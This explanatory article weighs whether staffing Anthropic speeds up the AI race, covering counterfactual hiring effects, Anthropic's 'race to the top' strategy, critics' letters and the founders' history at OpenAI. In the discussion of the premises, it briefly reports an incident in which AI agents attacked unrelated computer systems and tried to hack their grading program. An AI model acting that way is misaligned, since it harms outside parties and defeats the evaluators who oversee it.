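# Does staffing the most safety-conscious AI lab speed up the AI race?

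## What the question is and how a hire could affect the race

Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe go to work for a company that builds it. They usually pick the developer they judge most careful, which in most discussions means Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Their work may help a careful company stay among the leaders in the competition among AI companies, commonly called the AI race, where it can set standards that others follow. It may also bring about more powerful models sooner and push rival companies to hurry. People who share the same fears disagree about which effect is larger.

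In this debate, a safety-focused lab is whichever leading developer a given person trusts most to guard against catastrophe. The phrase describes a reputation, which other people may think is undeserved. PBS reports that Anthropic has long pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading companies. But *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says he knows many researchers who consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

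### What a frontier lab does

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is one of the few companies that build them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the main ones in the United States. Their engineers collect huge amounts of text, code and images and train a neural network to predict them, which takes months on large clusters of specialised chips. They then use reinforcement learning, which trains the network further on tasks with scored results, such as writing software that passes a set of tests. Other staff check the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The company sells access to the finished model and uses the revenue, along with investors' money, to buy chips for the next one.

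Models now do part of this work. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, cites Anthropic's disclosure to investors that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the extreme form of this development, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round.

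People in the field sort a lab's technical jobs into two kinds. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models more capable through better training methods and data and more efficient use of chips. Safety work is meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes studying what goes on inside a network, testing whether a model will deceive its users, protecting the model from theft, and advising governments on rules.

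Capabilities work and safety work are distinguished by their purpose, so they can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic about three months before publishing an open letter to the people still there, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). According to the letter, Zarkesh's job began in October 2024 with reinforcement learning research on computer use, meaning models that operate a computer as a person would, which is clearly capabilities work. Zarkesh later led a team that built internal research infrastructure, which is harder to classify because such tools can also serve safety researchers. Staff also move between the two kinds of work, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic with recently reassigning a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful to customers, so the same work can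 belong to both kinds whatever the researcher intended.

### Anthropic from 2021 to the end of 2026

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei's personal conflicts with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contributed. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) gives a higher number because it counts early recruits as well as founders. The new company described itself as a safety and research business. Anthropic had around 40 people when it announced its second round of funding.

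Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit that the company has chosen. Anthropic's chosen benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) compared versions of the charter and found that the 2021 wording was slightly different: "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

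A duty to balance leaves the directors wide discretion over how much profit to give up for safety, and OpenAI's commercial arm has the same legal form. Anthropic has also added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and generally have the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders.

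Anthropic had grown from 40 employees to more than 5,000 by December 2026, and its models were among the most capable, along with those of OpenAI and Google, though the ranking shifts from quarter to quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI over the summer, partly because customers disliked several of its models. Zarkesh says that as the company grew, its leaders went from being unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, to aiming to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually to thinking it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement (RSI).

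Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97, up 17% on the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Estimates of the company's value at that price vary widely, from $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*) to about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan, who adds that the value has since slipped closer to $1 trillion. OpenAI plans to list its own shares in 2027.

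### From one hire to a change in risk

Any claim that a hire speeds up the race, or makes it safer, rests on a chain of cause and effect that can fail at any link. A person joins the lab. The lab then produces a stronger or earlier model, or more safety research, than it otherwise would have. The extra output moves the frontier, or rivals respond to it, or both. As a result, the risk of a catastrophe rises or falls.

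The chain starts with the hire's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. If the person had declined, the lab would probably have hired someone else, perhaps someone nearly as good, and the person would have done something else with the time. An engineer who would otherwise have joined OpenAI moves effort from one frontier lab to another. An engineer who would otherwise have worked for a government regulator increases the total effort at frontier labs and reduces the effort going into oversight.

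Further along, much depends on whether the lab is ahead. Suppose Anthropic would reach some level of capability on June 1 and its nearest rival would reach it on June 10. A hire who saves Anthropic two days brings the first arrival of that capability forward to May 30. Now swap the companies, so that the rival is due on June 1 and Anthropic on June 10. The same two days of saved work leave the first arrival where it was. They only cut the rival's lead, the time by which it is ahead, from nine days to seven, and the hire affects the frontier only if the rival notices the narrower gap and works faster. (Two days is generous for one person. The arithmetic is the same for two hours.)

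Rivals can respond by spending more on chips and staff, releasing models with less testing, or copying a method Anthropic has published. They can also copy a safety practice, which is the response Anthropic hopes for.

The effect on risk depends on more than how much the dates change. An earlier arrival raises the risk if safety researchers would have used the lost time to make models safer, or if governments would have used it to write rules. It could lower the risk if it puts a more careful company in front when care matters most. A hire who does safety work can also reduce the risk without changing any date, for instance by finding a better way to detect deception in models and publishing it for every lab to use.

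### Three meanings of "accelerating the race"

In the letter, Zarkesh accuses Anthropic of pushing the frontier itself, helping China catch up, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on RSI, and hampering cooperation between companies and between countries. Critics often use the word "accelerate" to cover all such charges, although the charges describe different harms and require different evidence.

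One harm is acceleration in the strict sense, where a given level of dangerous capability first exists at an earlier date. Zarkesh's charge about China is related. It concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distilling Claude helps a Chinese company reach a capability sooner than it would have alone. The capability already exists by then, so distillation brings forward the date when a second party has it.

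Another is competitive pressure, the push on a developer to spend more and take less care because a rival is close or ahead. Pressure often leads to acceleration, but it can do damage even when it doesn't. For example, a company that cuts short the safety tests on a model it has already trained, to get it on sale, is taking less care but hasn't made any capability exist sooner.

A hire could also make AI labs less likely to agree to slow down, which is the harm that worries Zarkesh most. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors.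 People in the industry call such a slowdown "pacing the frontier". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will pace the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. If the leading companies will slow down only together, anything that makes them trust one another less also makes a slowdown less likely. Zarkesh adds that trust matters even when outsiders check compliance, because any agreement will leave ambiguities and judgment calls.

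A hire can speed up capabilities, put pressure on rivals, or make an international agreement less likely, and can do any one of these without the others. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train models may bring a capability forward, but if the employer keeps the method secret, rivals may feel no pressure until the product appears. A sales manager who wins large customers for an existing model puts pressure on OpenAI at once without making any model more capable. Someone on the policy staff who persuades officials that no agreement with China would hold may damage the prospects for one without doing any technical work.

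The effects of a hire can also conflict. A specialist who designs tests that every lab accepts as fair makes an agreement easier to reach, but the same tests may let the lab release its next model with more confidence and less delay. Staff can also work directly to improve the prospects for agreement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) describes a letter from employees of frontier labs who want the industry to be able to pace frontier development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and several Anthropic co-founders signed it. A person who takes a capabilities job and signs such a letter may speed up the race in one sense while trying to slow it in another.

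### The positions and the points in dispute

Anthropic defends its place at the frontier with a theory it calls a race to the top. A spokesperson quoted by Nolan said the aim is "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". People who accept the theory think careful researchers and engineers should staff the company, while opponents think that doing so mostly speeds up the race. The signatories of a statement promoted by the Future of Life Institute in November, including the author Steven Pinker and a co-founder of the AI company xAI, want the public to reject what they call Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Others would take a safety job there but refuse a capabilities one. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some departing employees have asked their former colleagues to consider whether they should keep working on the technology at all.

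These camps disagree about facts as well as values. They differ over how much one hire changes, whether Anthropic has sped up its rivals, and whether safety research has become a selling point. They also disagree about how much money and talent a reputation for safety brings in, and whether the company would give up a lead for safety. They dispute whether rivals copy its good practices or only become less willing to cooperate. Timelines, the estimates of when AI will match or exceed human experts in most work, affect all of these disputes, because a month lost to haste matters more when few months remain.

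## The case for staffing the safety-focused lab

The case for joining a safety-focused AI lab starts from the belief that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, calls the company's decision to build a technology it fears "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful developers.

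The slogan leaves out most of the argument. Anthropic gave the early full statement of it in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the current one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November.

### From a forecast to a company

Anthropic based its 2023 forecast of AI progress on past trends. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Training still cost far less than a project like the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more. When many companies know how to build these models and can raise the money, one company's refusal to build them does little to stop the rest. Anthropic wrote that it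 might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected.

A careful AI developer is worth having only if its care makes disaster less likely. Amodei argues that the odds depend on what developers do. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, in which a careful company would just add one more roll. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can understand its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

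The argument then needs a reason for the careful people to build frontier models themselves instead of studying smaller ones. Anthropic gave four in 2023:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers to fit a list of written principles, needs a model good enough to judge its own work.
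- Researchers need to see how each method holds up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce convincing evidence, and Anthropic expected that only people working with such models could do it.

Amodei (2026) supports this in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September), by comparing 2023's models with today's. He writes that studying the safety of 2023's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Today's models can, and he thinks researchers have an enormous amount to learn from them.

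Frontier models are so expensive that a research group building them becomes a competitor. Before the 2023 statement, someone considering a job on Anthropic's operations team interviewed its staff and published a post called *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*. At that time, the company had taken outside investment to keep up with rising costs and was hiring a product team. According to a reply to the post, Anthropic did not expect philanthropists to fund work on the best current models, let alone later ones. Askell and colleagues likewise treat commercial success as central to the mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. On this view, an engineer or salesperson who does no safety research still contributes to it.

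A company with leading models can also influence what happens outside the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI, explained how in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Such a company can invent safety measures that rivals can adopt and still compete. If being responsible helps it recruit, rivals have to become more responsible to keep up. It can also tell the world how its models behave, in tests and in use, whatever other companies decide to do.

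Karnofsky's example of a measure that companies can easily adopt comes from farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, because the change cost them little and protests looked bad, and Karnofsky guesses that half or more of the pledges have held. He accepts that such measures improve a situation without making it good, and he thinks getting the risk from AI really low will take government policy. But the egg campaigners pressured companies from outside, so their success supports looking for easily adopted measures more than it supports running a competitor.

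Being at the frontier might matter most when AI systems reach roughly human ability. In his interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin summarises Karnofsky's hope that even a few months with such systems could yield millions of person-years of work, much of it on safety, before far stronger systems arrive. A lab has to be at or near the frontier to have those systems in time, and its leaders have to care about safety to use them for safety work.

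Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem would be. If it is easy, serious failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is hard but solvable, the company's job is to find safe training methods and spread them. If nobody can solve it, the job is to gather evidence of that and warn the world's institutions so that they stop the development of dangerous systems. Even a pessimist could therefore see value in the strategy, provided that the company would recognise in time that the problem is unsolvable and act on it. Anthropic warned that an unsolvable problem might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist.

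### What the staff contribute

By 2025, Karnofsky thought Anthropic was competing at the frontier while still putting safety first, though he added that this might not last. He says that a few years earlier he was not sure any company could do both, and he thought Anthropic might have to choose between being irrelevant and acting like everyone else. A company trying to do both needs people who are very good at building models and who will also accept a delay when something looks unsafe.

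Staff are also supposed to act as a check on the company. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports employees saying that Anthropic filtered applicants for whether they took the risks of AI seriously, and that colleagues could question a release or a publication. Their doubts had sometimes delayed a decision. If careful people refuse to apply, the company will hire people who are less likely to object. However, people who take the job have usually accepted the company's strategy already, so they may question individual releases much more readily than the strategy itself. Growth also makes it harder to keep filtering applicants this way, a concern the piece raised when headcount had doubled three times in two years. The company has grown many times over since.

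Amodei argues that hiring also spreads good practices to other companies. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. A rival that keeps losing good candidates over a practice has a selfish reason to adopt it, so nobody has to agree to anything, and Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

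The mechanism is plausible, and it lets a capabilities researcher help spread safety practices, because rivals presumably listen most closely to the people they most wanted to hire. But the evidence here is Amodei's recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice because they think they should, which would give the rival a false impression of what recruits want.

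Amodei insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still far from adequate, and a worse one if a company can set an example from second place. Someone who thinks the practices are nearly good enough could agree that there are two races and still approve of the trade.

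### What would happen if Anthropic withdrew

Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Karnofsky agrees that joining such a race would be wrong in the way littering is. But he says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the AI race is different, because too many of the companies don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they don't mind taking them. If Anthropic announced that it was dropping out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier.

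Karnofsky also considers a larger exodus, in which everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stays away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow slightly, because fewer talented people would work on capabilities, and that the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace but thinks the exodus would be bad on balance. He thereby concedes that safety-minded staff speed up progress a little by working at AI companies.

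Wiblin argued that in 2019 the field had few serious competitors, and their leaders were much more worried than the newcomers are, so one company's restraint might have encouraged restraint in the others. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a withdrawal ten years earlier would have caused a bigger but still moderate slowdown, and that people would have done little with the extra time. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders might privately want to slow down. Karnofsky replied that he would be embarrassed if that proved true, and surprised if it applied to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

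Fourteen months later, Amodei called for slower progress, and both Musk and Sam Altman responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Praising a proposal is easy, and neither man had yet slowed anything, but their responses are still evidence against the claim that the other leaders simply want to race.

The important question is whether rivals would slow down if everyone did. A rival's delight at Anthropic's exit would not settle it, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma is also pleased when the other holds back. If rivals would keep going, Karnofsky's argument stands as he made it. If they would slow down, quitting alone is still a weak move, but an employee's most valuable contribution may be to help bring about a joint slowdown, and helping the company pull ahead could get in the way. A reader of Anthropic's 2023 statement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked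 whether the company would stop if OpenAI and DeepMind did, or saw itself in a race it had to win. Amodei partly answers this in his 2026 essays. He wants companies to coordinate on a slower pace, but he still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has a large financial stake in the company through her. That is a reason to check his estimates against other people's, but no one has measured what a withdrawal would do.

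### The premises of "better us than them"

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* includes an early list of what must be true for the plan to make sense. With the later arguments of Amodei and Karnofsky, the list grows to seven premises, some much better supported than others.

1. Powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic. This is easier to believe now than in 2021, because OpenAI and Google both have models of similar ability and would carry on. The forecasters did help to bring about what they forecast, however. Readers of the post pointed out that Amodei, whom staff had described as a former leader of safety work at OpenAI, also led the building of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the models that showed the world what scaling could do.

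2. Careful work can make the risk small. Mowshowitz calls this the only belief that could justify the strategy and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Events in 2026 have made it harder to take for granted. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. In October the company told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported.

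3. Safety researchers need a company that builds and sells frontier models. The contrast between the models of 2023 and those of 2026 is good evidence that researchers need access to strong models. It is weaker evidence that they need to own the company. Anthropic has begun giving its outside ("embedded") evaluators access much like an employee's, and if that becomes normal, more people could study frontier models without building them. Karnofsky himself says that organisations outside the labs do excellent safety work.

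4. The company speeds up safety more than it speeds up AI. If its work brings very powerful AI forward by six months and a reliable way of making it safe forward by a year, the world gains six months of margin. Reverse the two numbers and it loses six months. Nobody has a good estimate of either. Defenders told the post's author that OpenAI already meant to go as fast as possible, so a new competitor gave it no extra reason to hurry and might take some of its investors and customers. The price of being wrong has risen, because Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two, which he considers would have been of little use in 2023, could greatly reduce the risk.

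5. Other companies and governments respond to the leader. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, objected that the company had not explained why other labs would pay any attention to its safety work. Amodei's account of recruiting is an answer, and the real test is which practices rivals have since adopted. As for governments, Amodei points to a White House accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The accord fits the theory, though officials may have had reasons of their own.

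6. The company stays careful as the money and the pressure grow. Matuschak noted that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not discussed them. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to get there. He also finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei's own writing gives grounds for doubt: Quartz took his January 2026 essay to imply that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission, a claim that outsiders can check against its decisions.

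7. One more employee pushes in the same direction as the company. Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it, but a job applicant decides something much smaller. A person could be glad that Anthropic exists and still think that its next capabilities researcher will add more speed than safety. Another could regret its founding and think that, now it exists, it had better have careful people in it. Karnofsky does not believe that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work there. He explains his own choice partly by his marriage: nobody would have seen him as neutral at a nonprofit, so he had less to lose by joining.

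## The case that staffing it speeds up the race

Shaya Zarkesh believed much of the case for Anthropic when joining the company. Zarkesh still thinks the founders sincerely wanted powerful AI in the hands of people who understood its dangers and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. But Zarkesh left in the summer of 2026, partly because Zarkesh doubted that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Over the next three months, hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists strengthened that doubt.

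Some critics who share this doubt think nobody should have founded Anthropic, while others object mainly to how it behaves. Zarkesh is closest to the second group and thinks the company is now extraordinarily well placed to do good if it questions some of its own beliefs. Still others object only to doing capabilities work there.

### A duty to stay ahead

The letter claims that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, helping China through distillation and pressing its rivals towards recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh gives no measurements to support these claims.

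The claim about the frontier is plausible. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic was the first to release a model that could operate a computer's browser, though it is unclear how much later a rival would have done the same. The claim about China is similarly uncertain, because a Chinese company without access to Claude could have distilled OpenAI's models instead. As for pressure on rivals, defenders reply that OpenAI already meant to go as fast as it could. Zarkesh has talked to many people at other labs and may know better, but gives only a conclusion and doesn't report what they said.

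The letter's more original argument is that well-meaning people could speed up a race they fear. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify compromises on safety that protect its position. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind, and cites the company's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

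Some made-up numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds the first extremely powerful AI and 30% if a rival does. Raising Anthropic's chance of being first by ten percentage points then lowers the total risk by 1.5 points. The employee can justify work that makes everyone hurry, as long as the hurry adds less than 1.5 points. Now suppose the employee gets to know some people at OpenAI, finds them more careful than expected, and lowers the 30% to 18%. The same ten points now reduce the risk by only 0.3 points. If the hurry adds one point, work that seemed to make the world safer now seems to make it more dangerous, although only the employee's opinion of OpenAI has changed. (Even the first calculation is generous to Anthropic, because its rivals would probably go on to build such systems too.)

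Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI. The incentive also affects individuals, because people who take pride in doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh reports recognising the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, similarly reports that in Anthropic's early years Amodei regularly used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" when updating the staff. But she also reports that the founders had reasons for their distrust. Before they left OpenAI, Amodei and at least one other founder complained to board members that Altman let dissenters believe they had a say in decisions he had already made.

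That history points to the main weakness in Zarkesh's argument, which is that people can have a motive for believing something true. If OpenAI really is less careful, Anthropic's low opinion of it is correct, however convenient. Zarkesh therefore needs evidence about the rivals themselves, and points out that they have come to share many of Anthropic's concerns about AI and that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Labs guard these figures closely, and OpenAI published them with no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but allows that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity out of self-interest.

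In the letter, Zarkesh also fears that Anthropic will struggle to support any limit that weakens its competitive position, and will always find reasonable arguments against one. Outsiders can test this prediction. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's own figures on OpenAI's measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Zarkesh had already conceded that the measure is a very rough guide to the harm a model can do, so Kaplan's objections don't prove bad faith. A better test will be whether Anthropic accepts some other limit that weakens its competitive position.

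Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, the example it has set on safety and openness, its work with lawmakers and its efforts to warn people about AI. Anthropic has also delayed training its next frontier model and let outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Defenders can fairly cite these decisions as evidence that Anthropic will sometimes risk its position. Zarkesh agrees that they are meaningful sacrifices but finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world.

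### The founders' work at OpenAI

Another argument, which circulated among people in AI safety in 2025, is that Anthropic's founders were already moderate accelerationists before they started the company, in that they cared about safety but repeatedly chose to speed AI up.

In 2017, one of Amodei's teams at OpenAI was working on a safety project, training AI systems to follow human preferences. The team taught a simulated figure to do backflips by having people judge its attempts. Amodei wanted to try this on a system that people could talk to about their values. His colleague Alec Radford had built the first GPT language model, but it was too weak for this. According to Hao, the two worked together to train larger models, which led to GPT-2.

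For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, researchers called a model large if it needed a few dozen chips. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible to increase its lead, but not release the model immediately. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The team published a paper describing it. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had already co-written the paper on scaling laws, which showed other developers what to expect from larger models.

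After OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta urged their companies to do the same. Critics conclude that people who feared powerful AI did much to show others how to build it, and then founded another company to compete in building it.

The founders and their colleagues had three reasons for going fast, and the critics have an answer to each.

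The first argument was that someone else would soon have done it anyway. Critics reply that Google invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT, yet its leaders refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that nobody else in Silicon Valley or China put comparable money into scaling before ChatGPT.

Amodei also expected a lead to give OpenAI time to make its models safe before release. But although he controlled GPT-3's training, he did not control what the company did with the model, and OpenAI soon sold access to it, apparently against his wishes.

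The remaining reason was "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips keep getting better and more plentiful, someone may later scale up suddenly, leaving society little time to adjust. Paul Christiano, who worked on these projects at OpenAI, still thinks the effect was real. He guesses that avoiding the overhang did more good than the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that developers partly cause the overhang themselves, because training bigger models increases demand for chips and chipmakers respond by producing more.

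The history is good evidence that Anthropic's founders deliberately scaled language models faster than some of their colleagues wanted, but much weaker evidence of how much sooner the technology arrived because of them. One critic's estimate, that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT at least a few years sooner, is a guess. The executives at Google and Meta did not change course until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, well after the founders had left OpenAI, although ChatGPT grew out of their work. Defenders can add that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it then, which probably lost the company early customers and fame.

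Critics also see a pattern in which people worried about a leading lab respond by adding a competitor to the race. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership, and the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI under Altman. Zarkesh's account of self-trust would predict this pattern. Defenders can reply that the distrust was sometimes justified, and that leaving the field to a lab one distrusts has downsides too.

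Some people object to Anthropic's existence on principle, whatever its founders did before. They think nobody should compete to build something that could kill everyone, even if others will build it anyway. They compare this to most people's view that you may not kill one person to stop an assassin from killing two. A firm rule is useful because people who calculate the consequences for themselves make mistakes, often in favour of what they already wanted to do.

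Defenders reply that a rule against murder works because nearly everyone accepts it. When others break a rule in ways that threaten you, following it alone may not help, and many people who hate nuclear weapons would not want their country to give them up while others keep them. Those who object on principle answer that if a company worth about a trillion dollars closed for fear of causing human extinction, the shock might frighten the public and rivals' employees into demanding a halt. Holden Karnofsky, as the previous section described, expects rivals to be delighted instead. Both predictions are guesses, because no frontier lab has ever closed for such a reason.

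### Capabilities jobs that people would refuse elsewhere

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, says that dozens of people who would refuse to do capabilities work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind do it at Anthropic because they think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin thinks they are wrong and should not do that work, but he has no strong view on whether people should do alignment research there.

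If Samin is right, Anthropic's reputation draws people into capabilities work who would otherwise have stayed out, as well as moving engineers from one lab to another. He compares this with OpenAI's early years, when its nonprofit structure attracted many talented people.

But Samin gives no source for "dozens", and nobody has published a survey to check it against. Even if the number is right, it is a small share of Anthropic's staff. A few dozen people could still matter a lot, since small teams have made many of the field's important advances. The effect also depends on what they would have done instead. From Samin's point of view, losing a researcher who would otherwise have worked on safety at a university is a double loss, while losing one who would have given in and joined OpenAI after a year is hardly a loss.

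Some defenders answer by comparing budgets. One put the world's spending on capabilities at about $200 billion and on AI safety at about $0.1 billion. If a new company adds $10 billion to the first and $0.9 billion to the second, capabilities spending rises by 5% and safety spending becomes ten times as large. If progress follows spending, the company speeds up safety far more than capabilities, even though over 90% of its money goes to capabilities.

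The figures are rough, and the assumption that progress follows spending is doubtful. One critic argues that safety research may need a series of insights, each dependent on the last, so ten times the money would not produce results ten times as fast. The critic also points out that capabilities researchers have had a widely recognised breakthrough every few years, while alignment researchers have had none in about two decades. Defenders reply that capabilities research also progressed slowly for decades until hardware became powerful enough.

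The comparison is also less useful to someone choosing a job, because it describes what the whole company adds, while a capabilities researcher adds directly only to capabilities work, which has the larger budget. To claim a share of the safety benefit, that researcher has to argue, as Anthropic does, that better models bring in the money and influence the safety work needs. A safety researcher there does not need that argument.

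At least one former critic of Anthropic now advises people who insist on doing capabilities work to do it at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as the second choice, because both have safety teams and a better safety culture. This advice and Samin's argument could both be right, since the advice is for people who would do capabilities work anyway, while Samin's argument is about people who do it only because the employer is Anthropic.

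### Objections to how the company behaves

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether Anthropic should exist. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), published under his online name, he leaves open whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who builds it has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders don't act as their own stated beliefs require.

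In one of his examples, a September interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. He had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Fortune reported.

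Amodei's defenders can point out that he has published two essays calling for a slower pace, and that Anthropic warns investors of existential risk in its share prospectus. These are real efforts to change the circumstances, and few companies have done as much. Almost any company would fail Soares's standard of doing everything possible. His complaint about the interview is harder to dismiss, because a plain answer would have caused Amodei little harm beyond some embarrassment.

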